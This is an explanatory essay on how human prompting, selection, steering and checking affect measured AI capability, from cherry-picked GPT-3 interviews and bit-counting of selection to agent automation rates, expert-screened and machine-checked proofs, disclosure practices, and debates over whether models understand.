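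After several readers were impressed, Lsusr added a note saying that the answers were "cherry picked". Lsusr hadn't counted the attempts but said that an answer rarely took more than ten, and that changing the prompts had mattered more than throwing answers out. Lsusr had also kept the first half of some answers and regenerated the rest, cut others short, and removed a passage in which the economist Robin Hanson joined the conversation.

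One reader complained that Lsusr's choices were misleading because they hid GPT-3's known tendency to lose coherence in long texts. Another said it was impossible to tell how good GPT-3 was without knowing whether each answer was the best of 2, 10 or 100. Others were less bothered. One experienced user assumed that all published GPT-3 text was selected, and another pointed out that a post can be written just for fun.

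Lsusr answered the complaints by posting five unselected replies to each of two prompts. All five replies to the opening greeting were usable, such as "Let's get this over with, then." The replies to the other prompt, a longer remark about biases and the search for truth, were worse. One was just "Yes." Another changed the subject to Yudkowsky's future projects. A third called the grand unified theory of rationality correct but useless, then recommended a book without giving its title. GPT-3 could produce good replies fairly often, but a reader of the published interview would have overestimated how often.

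Selection improved only the qualities Lsusr was looking for. In one chosen answer, the simulated Yudkowsky traces his Harry Potter story to a bad mood in late 2001, though the real Yudkowsky began publishing it in 2010. The answer is in character, as the interview required, but it isn't reliable as history.

Lsusr's questions also helped. When the simulated Yudkowsky says "That's the best advice I can give you", he is referring to advice that Lsusr gave in the line before. Counting rejected answers would miss this contribution.

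### Measuring selection in bits

A commenter on Lsusr's post suggested measuring the selection by the KL divergence between the outputs GPT-3 writes on its own and those that people publish. The commenter also described a way to count the bits of selection, in which the user repeatedly divides the possible continuations into two equally likely halves. Choosing a half adds one bit, and letting a coin decide adds none. A user who generates three paragraphs and then either picks one or goes back a step has four options, so this choice counts as two bits.

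The interview has about 20 answers. If Lsusr had picked each one from ten candidates, the choices would have added at most 66 bits in total. The answers total about 600 words, or 3,300 characters, so they contain roughly 3,300 bits at one bit per character. Selection would then have supplied about 2% of the information in GPT-3's half of the conversation.

Those few bits can still greatly change how a long text reads. Suppose GPT-3 gives an acceptable answer 30% of the time. Without selection, the chance that all 20 answers in an interview are acceptable is about one in 29 billion. But a user who redraws each bad answer before going on will get 20 acceptable answers after about 67 draws on average. This selection adds 1.7 bits per answer, or 35 bits in total. Readers were therefore right that selection can hide a lack of coherence, even though GPT-3 wrote nearly all the text.

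The same measure can track progress from one model to the next. Gwern Branwen, a writer who experimented with GPT-3 for months in 2020, reported reading 50 to 100 of GPT-2's poems to find one worth showing, but only about five of GPT-3's once the prompt was right. If his standard stayed the same, the selection needed for a good poem fell from about six bits to a little over two.

### Redrawing and best of *n*

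How many bits a selection costs depends on the procedure as well as on the number of outputs. Suppose a user keeps drawing outputs until one is acceptable, and a share *a* of the model's outputs are. An acceptable output *y* that had probability *p*(*y*) before now has probability *p*(*y*)/*a*, and the others have none. The divergence is therefore

$$D=\sum_{y\ \text{acceptable}}\frac{p(y)}{a}\,\log_2\frac{p(y)/a}{p(y)}=\log_2\frac{1}{a}$$

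If one output in eight is acceptable, this costs three bits.

Another user always draws *n* outputs and keeps the best. To work out the cost, give every possible output a rank *u* between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), so that the model's outputs are equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. All *n* outputs fall below *u* with probability *u*ⁿ, so the best one has the probability density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. In nats, the divergence is

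$$D=\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For *n* = 8 this is 1.20 nats, or about 1.7 bits. Both users draw eight outputs on average, but the results differ.

| | Redraw until the output is in the top eighth | Keep the best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs drawn | 8 on average, with no upper limit | Always 8 |
| Divergence | 3 bits | 1.7 bits |
| Chance that the output is in the top eighth | 100% | 66% |

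The user who stops at eight sometimes gets only mediocre outputs and has to accept one. The other user never accepts a mediocre output, but has to draw more than 16 outputs about 12% of the time.

Choosing one of eight outputs contributes only 1.7 bits of information to what readers see. Someone who can see all eight needs three bits to identify the user's choice, as with any eight equally likely options, but about 1.3 of those bits are information about the seven rejected outputs, namely that none of them was better. People who see only the published output never receive that information.

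The formula gives the most information that this kind of picking can add, because it assumes that no two outputs are equally good. If the user cares only whether an answer is right, and the model is right one time in eight, keeping the best of eight gives a right answer 66% of the time and adds only 1.1 bits.

Additional draws add less and less. Doubling a large *n* adds about one bit, so picking the best of 100 outputs adds at most 5.2 bits and picking the best of 1,000 at most 8.5. Many people can also share the work of selection. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a forum discussion, points out that people share their interesting transcripts and not the dull ones, and that other readers then upvote and repost the most interesting of those. If 1,000 people each generate one transcript and only the best becomes famous, the person who generated it can truthfully say it was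 a first attempt.

Branwen's essay *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* uses such counts to estimate how much a person contributes to an AI-generated picture, with an illustration of an eye in a jar as the example.

| Contribution | Bits, at most |
|---|---|
| More than 9,000 earlier ratings that taught the image generator Branwen's taste | 13 |
| A reference picture for the style | 9 |
| A prompt of about eight words | 20 |
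| Five to ten rounds of picking one of four pictures | 20 |
| Erasing and regenerating part of the picture | 2.1 |
| Choosing how to enlarge it | 1 |
| Total | 65 |

These are upper limits, and the limit for picking can be much lower. Keeping the best of four shifts the distribution by at most 0.9 bits, so ten rounds add no more than about nine bits to what viewers see. The essay compares the total with a typical blog illustration, which uses the first result from a prompt of one to three words and contains less than ten bits. Branwen's picture had about six times as much information but took perhaps 100 times as much effort, partly because many of the rejected pictures were malformed. A better generator would save that effort without needing more information from the user.

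Picking the most accurate medical advice and picking the most reassuring can both count as three bits of selection, so the number of bits doesn't show which quality a person selected for. Like ratings, selection helps most when mistakes are easy to see.

### Critics select too

People who want to show that a model is stupid can choose its worst outputs. In 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a list of GPT-3's failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it without smelling anything and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another example, GPT-3 had a lawyer with a stained suit decide to wear a bathing suit to court.

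Marcus and Davis disclosed that they had first tried their questions on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those it answered reasonably. They kept no record of how many they dropped. GPT-3 then succeeded on 71 of the remaining 157, failed on 70 and gave flawed answers to 16. They warned that these totals are essentially meaningless because they had designed the questions to be hard and some were near duplicates.

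Selecting questions this way can make a model look much less accurate than it is. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of correctly answering each of 50 easier questions and a 30% chance for each of 50 harder ones, so its true accuracy is 60%. A tester asks each question once and drops the ones the model gets right. On average, five of the easier questions and 35 of the harder ones are left. When the tester asks these again, the model gets an average of 37.5% right. If the model always gave the same answer to the same question, it would get none of them right, whatever its true accuracy.

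GPT-3's failure on the grape juice story shows that it couldn't be trusted with a practical question in this form, but is weaker evidence about whether it had learned that people drink grape juice. GPT-3's task was to continue the text, and a story in which someone can't smell a drink, is very thirsty and swallows it anyway sounds like the beginning of a poisoning. A death is a plausible continuation even if grape juice is harmless. When a prompt describes something surreal, an equally surreal continuation may be the best prediction.

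Marcus and Davis acknowledged that a different prompt could get the right answer. When they put the story into a two-option quiz about mixtures, some dangerous and some fine, GPT-3 picked "safe". But they objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. The correct answer is also weak evidence. A guess between two options is right half the time, so the answer provides at most one bit of evidence, and Marcus and Davis knew which answer they were hoping for when they wrote the quiz. A better test would put many mixtures into the same quiz, including some with bleach, and see whether GPT-3 could tell the dangerous ones from the safe ones.

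Who gets to test a model also affects which results people see. OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague had to run their experiments. Six years later, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) complained that enthusiasts had received an advance look at the new model and sceptics had not. He still called the model impressive, and thought the key question was how robust its abilities were. Robustness depends on how often the model succeeds and fails, which can't be worked out from a sceptic's list of failures or an enthusiast's list of successes.

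### Can a failure prove ignorance?

Branwen concluded from cases like the grape juice that sampling can prove a model knows something but can't prove it doesn't. A model can fail because of a bad prompt or bad settings, much as a student can fail a test because of anxiety. On this view, one should ask whether any prompt works, not whether a particular one does.

A reply in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* puts rough numbers on this argument. Picking the best output can make a result that appears once in 100 tries look as if it appears every time, a distortion of under seven bits. Bad prompts and settings can make an output that would appear every time appear only once in billions of tries, a distortion of at least 30 bits. These figures are only illustrations, but settings can indeed hide a right answer. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 50% and the right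 one 45%. At temperature zero it will give the wrong answer every time, and a tester who repeats the question will conclude that the model doesn't know the right one. At a higher temperature, the right answer appears in nearly half the tries.

Failed prompts can't prove that a model lacks an ability, since a prompt nobody has tried might work. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 would have looked like solid evidence of inability until someone changed two settings. But repeated failures are still evidence. If a prompt fails 300 times in a row, its success rate is very probably below 1%. If many sensible prompts all fail that often, any remaining ability is out of practical reach for now. Li and Liu use practical reach to distinguish eliciting an ability from creating one. Without such a limit, no result could count against the claim that a model knows something.

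The claim about presence needs more qualification, because a model can also get a right answer by luck. One forum user reported that GPT-3 had correctly worked out how many cookies there are on four plates with two on each. Another user tried the question on AI Dungeon 20 times before getting "There are 4 cookies, so the answer is 8." A model that picked a number from one to ten at random each time would have an 88% chance of getting eight at least once in 20 tries. The reasoning in the answer is also wrong, so it is little evidence that the model can multiply. As with pass@k, a rare success is stronger evidence of ability when the answer is long and hard to guess.

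The prompt can supply the knowledge too. A prompt that contains the answer nearly always works, so finding a working prompt does not by itself show that the model is competent. To count as evidence, the wording has to work on questions that its author had not seen when writing it. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* suggests that testers record every redraw, describe the whole range of outputs and publish some failures. It also suggests rewording each prompt several times, because a person would treat two versions of the same story alike and a model may not.

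Even when a model passes such a test, Marcus and Davis's objection still matters to anyone who relies on the model. Suppose a question has ten natural wordings, and the model gives the right answer to three and the same wrong answer to the other seven. The model has the knowledge by Branwen's standard, but a user who asks once will get the right answer 30% of the time, and a user who tries all ten wordings and trusts the most common answer will get it wrong.

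## How much steering and checking AI agents still need

A user can judge a short answer and ask for another in seconds, but when an agent has worked for hours on a video game or a proof, the user may need hours to find out whether the result is any good. People also have many chances to help during a long task, and the finished work rarely shows how often they did.

### Four kinds of help

Suppose an engineer wants an agent to make a company's chatbot respond faster. The engineer first chooses the goal, which includes deciding that speed matters more than memory use. An hour later the agent is rewriting code that causes only 2% of the delay, so the engineer steers it towards the slow part. When the agent finishes, the engineer checks the new code by reading and timing it. The code crashes on empty messages, and the engineer repairs it by adding two lines.

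Needing a person to choose the goal is weak evidence against an agent's ability, since a human contractor would need a goal too. Steering matters more, because it can supply the hardest part of the task. If the main difficulty was finding the slow part of a program, an engineer who points it out in one sentence has solved it and left the agent the routine work. Checking may take the engineer longer than everything else they do, but a yes-or-no verdict adds at most one bit of information to the result. If the engineer also repairs the code, they may contribute anything from two lines to the whole program.

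People may still need to check an agent's work even when it rarely needs repair. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one job out of 100 and nobody can tell which without checking, a careful company will check all 100 and repair one. The measured rate of human involvement is then 100% if it includes every job a person checked, but 1% if it includes only repairs.

### Freelance projects judged against a professional's work

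One way to measure an agent's ability is to give it a goal and leave it alone. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Half took the professionals more than 11.5 hours, and a few took over 100.

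The agent gets the client's brief and any files needed for the job. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking criteria, like the rubrics some developers use in training, but work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards.

The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The October 2025 figure in the table comes from Mazeika and colleagues, and the others come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

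| Agent | Reported | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, the best of six agents | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

In 2025 many of the failures were crude. Mazeika and colleagues sorted evaluators' comments on roughly 400 pieces of work and found poor quality in 46%, missing parts in 36%, corrupt or unusable files in 18% and inconsistencies in 15%. Some pieces had several faults. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and in another project a house looked different from one 3D view to the next. Many failures occurred because the agents couldn't check their own work, especially when that meant looking at a building or playing a game.

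Those shares come from agents that are now obsolete. A client would reject a corrupt file or a video that stops after eight seconds, so a model that passes 41% of the time probably avoids many of these faults. Anthropic also advertises that Fable 5.2 tests its own work as it goes. If so, more of the remaining failures should be in quality and consistency, which take a client longer to notice.

The client doesn't know in advance which projects are in the 41%. Three evaluators, averaging 11.4 minutes each, spend about half an hour on a project. A freelancer could give an 11.5-hour job to an agent, spend half an hour checking the result, and redo the job from scratch if it fails. With a 2.5% automation rate, the freelancer would average 11.7 hours per project, slightly more than without the agent. With a 41.3% rate, the average would fall to 7.3 hours. Repairing the failures instead of starting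 again would save more time.

Clients will often take longer to check an agent's work than the evaluators did, because they won't have a professional's version to compare it with. The goals were also unusually clear. Each brief came from the professional who had done the job, which ensured that it contained enough information, and Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to the client. An agent that does well on such briefs may still need a lot of steering from a client who isn't sure what they want.

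### Who steers the code?

AI developers use agents to build their own software, and some publish how often people intervene. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code in 2026, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

The 88% counts every change that needed human help, whether a one-line hint or a complete rewrite, so it doesn't measure how much of the work people did. A fairly reliable agent can also produce a figure this high. If a typical change takes ten steps, and the agent gets each step right 81% of the time without help, it will complete only 12% of changes alone. If the agent then improves and engineers respond by giving it longer tasks, the figure may stay at 88%.

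EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's published figures for a different measure, the share of research tasks that agents finish without human intervention.

| Time the task would take a person | Finished without intervention, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents seem to run into trouble mainly on certain kinds of tasks. When tasks were twice as long, October's success rate fell from 46% to 35%. If agents ran into trouble at a steady rate, doubling the length would have squared the success rate, lowering it to 21%. OpenAI's figures for different kinds of work fit this explanation. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running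 finished models. A researcher who knows which kinds of tasks agents handle well can leave them alone on those tasks much more often than the averages suggest.

OpenAI warns that researchers could have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise since March may not be purely a gain in ability. The figures would go up if researchers had learned to avoid tasks that agents fail, and down if they had become more ambitious. Researchers have come to depend on the agents. Asked a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep them.

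Writing more code doesn't always speed up research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though agents had automated parts of it. Suppose writing code takes up 30% of a project and agents make it ten times faster. The project still takes 73% as long as before, and longer if people have to spend more time reading the agents' code. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, identifies this review as the next bottleneck.

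Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since given a more enthusiastic account. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes a late November interview in which he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Things may have changed since October, or he may have been using a looser standard than the report's. Neither account implies that people have stopped choosing the goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people there still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

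### Experts who screen candidate proofs

Mathematics is a good place to study checking separately from steering, because experts can usually agree on whether a proof is right. In early 2026, Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, which describes how an agent called Aletheia did on 700 problems listed as open on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions.

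| Stage | Who or what decided | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | Researchers | 700 |
| Candidate solutions | The agent, by checking its own proofs | 212 |
| Solutions with a clear verdict | Mathematicians | 200 |
| Technically correct | Mathematicians | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | Mathematicians | 13 |

Eight of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, which left five solutions that seemed new. Mathematicians therefore had to judge 40 candidates for each one. The agent had filtered out 488 of its own failed attempts, but 137 of the 200 solutions it let through were fundamentally flawed.

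The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* contrasts this record with Aletheia's successes, which include disproving a decade-old conjecture and catching an error that cryptography experts had missed. These successes are strong evidence of ability, even though the 187 of 200 candidates that were not accepted strongly suggest that nobody could have relied on Aletheia without an expert. By the measure used earlier for selection, going from 200 candidates to 13 takes about four bits per accepted solution, so the experts added very little of the mathematics, though they did a lot of work.

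Fifty of the solutions were technically correct but answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask. Suppose someone asks whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers, meaning positive ones, but doesn't say so. Setting every variable to zero may then be a valid but worthless answer. To reject it, a mathematician has to know what would make the question interesting.

### Proofs that a program checks

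On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof solved one of the Millennium Prize problems by showing that a smooth outside force can make the equations "blow up", producing infinite speeds. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, that adds up to about a century of work. No group of experts could have screened that much output the way Feng and colleagues' mathematicians did, but a computer could check the finished proof.

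To use a proof checker such as Lean, someone writes the theorem in a formal language in which every term has an exact definition. The proof is a series of steps in the same language. A small program tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and it rejects the whole proof if a single step fails. Confident wording and length don't affect the result. The result can also serve as a reward in training on checkable answers.

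A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the theorem as someone wrote it, which may not be the theorem they had in mind. For example, *n* − 1 is smaller than *n* for every whole number *n* from zero upwards. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. A careless translation of the claim into Lean is therefore false, and Lean would accept a one-line disproof of it. This mistake is easy to spot, but a similar one may not be in a theorem that rests on hundreds of definitions.

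If Aletheia could have written its 137 flawed proofs in formal language, a proof checker would have rejected them without anyone having to read them. It would have accepted the 50 answers to the wrong question if the formal statements had contained the same misreadings. A proof checker therefore spares experts the most laborious part of their work, which is finding errors, but they still have to judge whether the statement matches what people meant. That takes much less work, because they need to read only the statement and its definitions, and confirm that the proof adds no extra assumptions.

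People also decide which statement is worth proving. The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem allows a blowup caused by a smooth outside force, so OpenAI's theorem counts. Many mathematicians care more about the case with no outside force. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved blowup for that case in November, with heavy use of AI, as Terence Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. Both results have machine-checkable proofs, but a proof checker can't determine which result matters more, whether an idea is new, or who had it first.

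### How far did people guide the search?

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Nobody yet knew what the system did. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

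Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to those transcripts. If that is right, the idea didn't leak from the Copenhagen team's chats. Anthropic's statement doesn't cover how people worded the task, where they told the agents to look or which early results they asked the agents to follow up.

A small amount of guidance could have greatly shortened the search. Imagine a database with a million groups of related genes, only one of which contains the new system. A biologist who suspects that it lies in a certain set of 1,000 can tell the agents so in one sentence. That sentence supplies about ten bits of information and makes the search 1,000 times shorter. The 950 agents worked for about 20,000 hours in total. If they had such a hint, they might have needed 20 million hours without it. The published discovery would look the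 same either way, and "Claude searched the databases" would be true in both cases. There is no evidence that anyone gave such a hint, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

The Navier–Stokes proof led to a similar dispute. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months couldn't have influenced its model. Even a rumour that a method works can help people choose which of many approaches to assign 10,000 agents to. The proof checker can't settle the dispute, because it checks whether the proof is correct, not where the idea came from.

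Looser descriptions of human involvement are no easier to interpret. Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, describe Google's model as solving research problems "under direction from expert mathematicians and scientists". Direction could mean picking the problem or supplying the key idea whenever the model got stuck.

Access to a company's internal evidence helps less than one might hope. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence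 also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it meant.

### What a report of AI work should disclose

Some researchers already describe the division of labour well enough for readers to tell which results are evidence about the model alone. In a 2026 paper on sets of whole numbers in which none divides another, Jared Lichtman, Terence Tao and colleagues credit the initial proof of one theorem to an autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro. For another theorem, they name the construction and intermediate results that people contributed. They also state that the human authors wrote and reviewed the final proofs.

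Most announcements could follow their example and add what a reader needs to judge reliability as well:

| Subject | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Goal | Who chose it, the exact instructions, and how many other goals the team tried and dropped |
| Steering | Every message people sent after the start, with the time |
| Attempts | The number of agents and runs, and how many results the team discarded |
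| Checking | Who or what did it, how long it took and how much failed |
| Repair | The agent's last version next to the published one |
| Earlier knowledge | Relevant unpublished work that the team or the model could have seen |

The most important item to report is the text of the human's messages to the agent. A count of interventions would treat "keep going" and "try the second family of enzymes" alike, even though the first only encourages the agent and the second gives it a solution.

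Better still, the team could run the task again with fresh agents, the same goal and none of the later messages. The more the success rate drops, the more the steering contributed, and if the agents fail every time, it was essential. The team would have to do this before publishing, because afterwards the agents might find the answer online. A single rerun wouldn't be enough for a task at which agents succeed one time in five.

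Companies will want to keep some of this secret. They could give the full log to an outside auditor before announcing a result, and agree in advance not to redact a few facts, such as how many instructions people gave and whether any instruction contained part of the answer.

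## What dependence on people says about competence

If a company disclosed every message, failed attempt and correction behind a piece of AI work, two readers could accept the whole log and still disagree about what it shows. One might take the corrections as proof that the model understands nothing. The other might credit the work to pre-training, to the feedback the model received, or to the people and the model together. Experiments can at least partly test the premises behind each reading.

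### Does correction cover up a lack of understanding?

Gary Smith argued that GPT-3 did not understand the simple questions it answered absurdly, because nobody who understood them would answer that way. The answers improved only after people had worked on them, so on this view the understanding belongs to those people. Gary Marcus argued that someone who understands a story can cope when it is told differently, so a system that succeeds with one wording and fails with another has probably not grasped the meaning.

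InstructGPT's improvement carried over to prompts from customers who had played no part in its training. If these arguments are right, it shouldn't have carried over far, just as memorising the corrections to one exam doesn't prepare a student for the next. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test. The researchers used rewards to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on four artificial systems of algebra, designed so that the models couldn't have met them in pre-training. All 12,800 training problems had one step, and the 800 test problems had two to five. The models learned to solve some test problems that they couldn't solve before, although nobody had corrected any of their multi-step answers. Their accuracy on whole problems correlated with the product of their accuracies on the steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96. Models have also produced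 machine-checked proofs of open problems, where nobody had a right answer to correct them with.

Marcus's premise about wording still has support. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a test in which GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the code was the same in both cases. Newer reasoning models do much better, but the likelihood of the answer still affects them. Models have also correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to use it.

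These failures are evidence against a fully general skill, but they don't rule out a partial one. A system that had learned nothing about the code would almost never guess a whole unlikely sentence, let alone 13% of the time.

### Parrots and an octopus

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has an argument that doesn't depend on models making mistakes. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which she wrote with Gebru and colleagues, describes a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Bender defended the phrase "stochastic parrots" in a 2026 post, *Stochastic Parrots*, and has since added another, "synthetic text extruding machine".

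The argument is that a model trained on text receives only the form of language, while meaning connects that form to something outside language. If so, the model can't learn meaning, and readers supply whatever meaning they find in its output. More corrections wouldn't help, since they are also text.

Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with an imagined octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the islanders' messages and eventually impersonates one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander asks for help against a bear, it has nothing useful to say because it has never had access to the things the words refer to.

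The web contains a great deal of text about bears, so a model trained on it could probably give decent advice. The argument must then be that good advice isn't evidence of understanding either. Bender (2026) takes roughly this position in *Artificial Intelligence*. Developers infer general capabilities from scores on particular tests, and Bender considers such claims unsupported unless someone can explain how the system produces its answers. The model may only be generating likely words that the testers interpret as reasoning.

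Some philosophers and cognitive scientists reject the premise about meaning. The meaning of "prime number" may lie mostly in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. People can also refer to a mathematician who died long before they were born, because they belong to a community that has kept using the name. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) goes further and adopts the linguist Mańczak's view that language is the totality of texts. On this account, models get facts wrong because they model only language.

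There is also evidence that text contains more about the world than the octopus story suggests. In models trained only on text, the relations between colour words resemble the relations between colours in human perception. Given a few examples of direction words in a text grid, GPT-3 could work out others. It still could when researchers rotated the whole grid, but not when they scrambled the directions.

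Bender's demand for an explanation is reasonable, and experiments on small models have begun to provide one. Researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the rules or a board. They could then read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in that position. It had evidently learned to keep track of the board and used this to predict moves.

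A similar experiment had a worse result. Models trained on taxi routes in Manhattan predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but did badly when researchers introduced unusual detours. The street map implied by their predictions was full of impossible streets. The training data may explain the difference. Othello models trained on random games passed tests of coherence that a model trained on championship games failed, probably because random play covers many more positions. So the same kind of training can produce a real model of the world or a patchwork that only looks like one, and it may not be possible to tell which from test scores alone.

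### How rare can a success be?

The writer janus thinks of a base model as a simulator that computes how a text might continue, much as a market simulator computes how prices might develop from some starting conditions. The model's training text includes work by experts and by beginners, so predicting all of it well requires being able to write like either. The prompt determines which of them the model imitates. If it imitates a beginner, its mistakes reflect that character's ability rather than the best the model can do.

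People choose which of the model's abilities appear, whether by writing a prompt, picking an output or training the model to play one helpful character all the time, but they don't give it those abilities. Gwern Branwen expressed a version of this view when he claimed that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. The 2026 measurements of task complexity support the view for school mathematics, where a few hundred bytes brought out most of the improvement.

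But a user who picks one success from a million outputs has done something too. Let *p* be the model's success rate, and let *g* be the success rate of a source that has no relevant ability and just guesses. Then

$$\log_2\frac{1}{g}=\log_2\frac{p}{g}+\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

The left side is the information needed to go from guessing to answering correctly every time. The model provides the first part of the right side, and the person who selects the answer provides the second.

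If the answer to a competition problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, a random guess is right once in 1,000 tries, so the total is about 10 bits. When a model is right once in 50 tries, it provides 4.3 bits and the selector provides 5.6. The two contribute equally when the model is right about once in 32 tries. If the model only guesses, *p* equals *g* and the selector provides all the bits.

A long proof is different. Suppose fluent nonsense would be a valid proof once in 2²⁰⁰ tries, and a model succeeds once in a million. The model then provides 180 of the 200 bits, even though someone had to reject about a million failures. So the success rate below which the selector deserves the credit depends on how hard the answer is to guess.

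The calculation assumes that people only select from the model's outputs. If the prompt contains the key idea, the person who wrote it supplied part of what the calculation counts as the model's share. The calculation also counts a success that would take a trillion tries as the model's own, although nobody would ever see it.

### When feedback puts a problem within reach

Wang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining ability as what a model can do in practice. If a model never solves a problem despite extensive sampling, it lacks the ability to solve it. By this definition, training that only makes each step of a long solution more reliable can create an ability, if the model starts to solve problems it never solved before. They accept that the training may not have taught the model any new facts.

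They count a problem as unsolvable if the success rate is below 2.3%, roughly the highest rate that is plausible after 128 failures in a row. They count it as solvable if the rate is at least 12.5%, or one try in eight. In their example, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. If training raises the rate per step to 70%, the model solves the problem 16.8% of the time.

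Before training, a model with a 0.24% success rate would have a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 tries and a 91% chance in 1,000. Someone with a good checker and a modest budget would therefore say the training elicited an ability the model already had. If the problem has ten steps, though, the same training raises the success rate from one in 169,000 to one in 35, which for most users amounts to a new ability.

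Whether feedback creates an ability therefore depends partly on how many tries people have the budget for. Li and Liu accept this, since they define what is reachable relative to a budget. As computing gets cheaper, some cases that now count as creating an ability will look like eliciting one. The difference still isn't arbitrary, because those abilities really were impractical to reach without feedback on the earlier budget.

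The simulator view and the view that feedback creates abilities are closer than they seem, because on either view the steps could have come from pre-training. They differ on whether being able to do each step amounts to being able to do the whole task. We usually think it doesn't in people. For example, a pianist who can play every bar of a sonata separately may still be unable to perform it.

### People and model as one system

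The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of someone's mind if the person consults it as reliably as others consult their memory, because it then does the same job. *Agentic Large Language Models* applies this idea to AI agents, whose scaffolds often store notes outside the model. An ability that the model lacks on its own may belong to the model and scaffold together.

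One could extend the argument to people. If a model gives good results only with the help of writers, raters, prompters and reviewers, perhaps the competence belongs to all of them. Anna Rogers, a researcher in language processing, argues that dependence on people is unavoidable when human knowledge is a large part of what the model has to learn (Rogers, 2026). Synthetic text can teach the format of a summary, but the facts have to keep coming from people. Digital Humanities Now's *Editors’ Choice* (2026) summarises a similar view from Salvaggio, who holds that models transform text rather than write it, and that the human prompt informs the quality of the response.

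What happens when the people leave depends on what they were doing:

| Who leaves | What is lost |
|---|---|
| Raters, after training has ended | Nothing at first, though the model stops improving from their ratings |
| Mathematicians who judge finished proofs | Assurance that a given proof is right |
| An engineer who tells an agent where the problem lies | Possibly the ability to do the task |
| Writers of new text | Knowledge of events the model has no other way to learn about |

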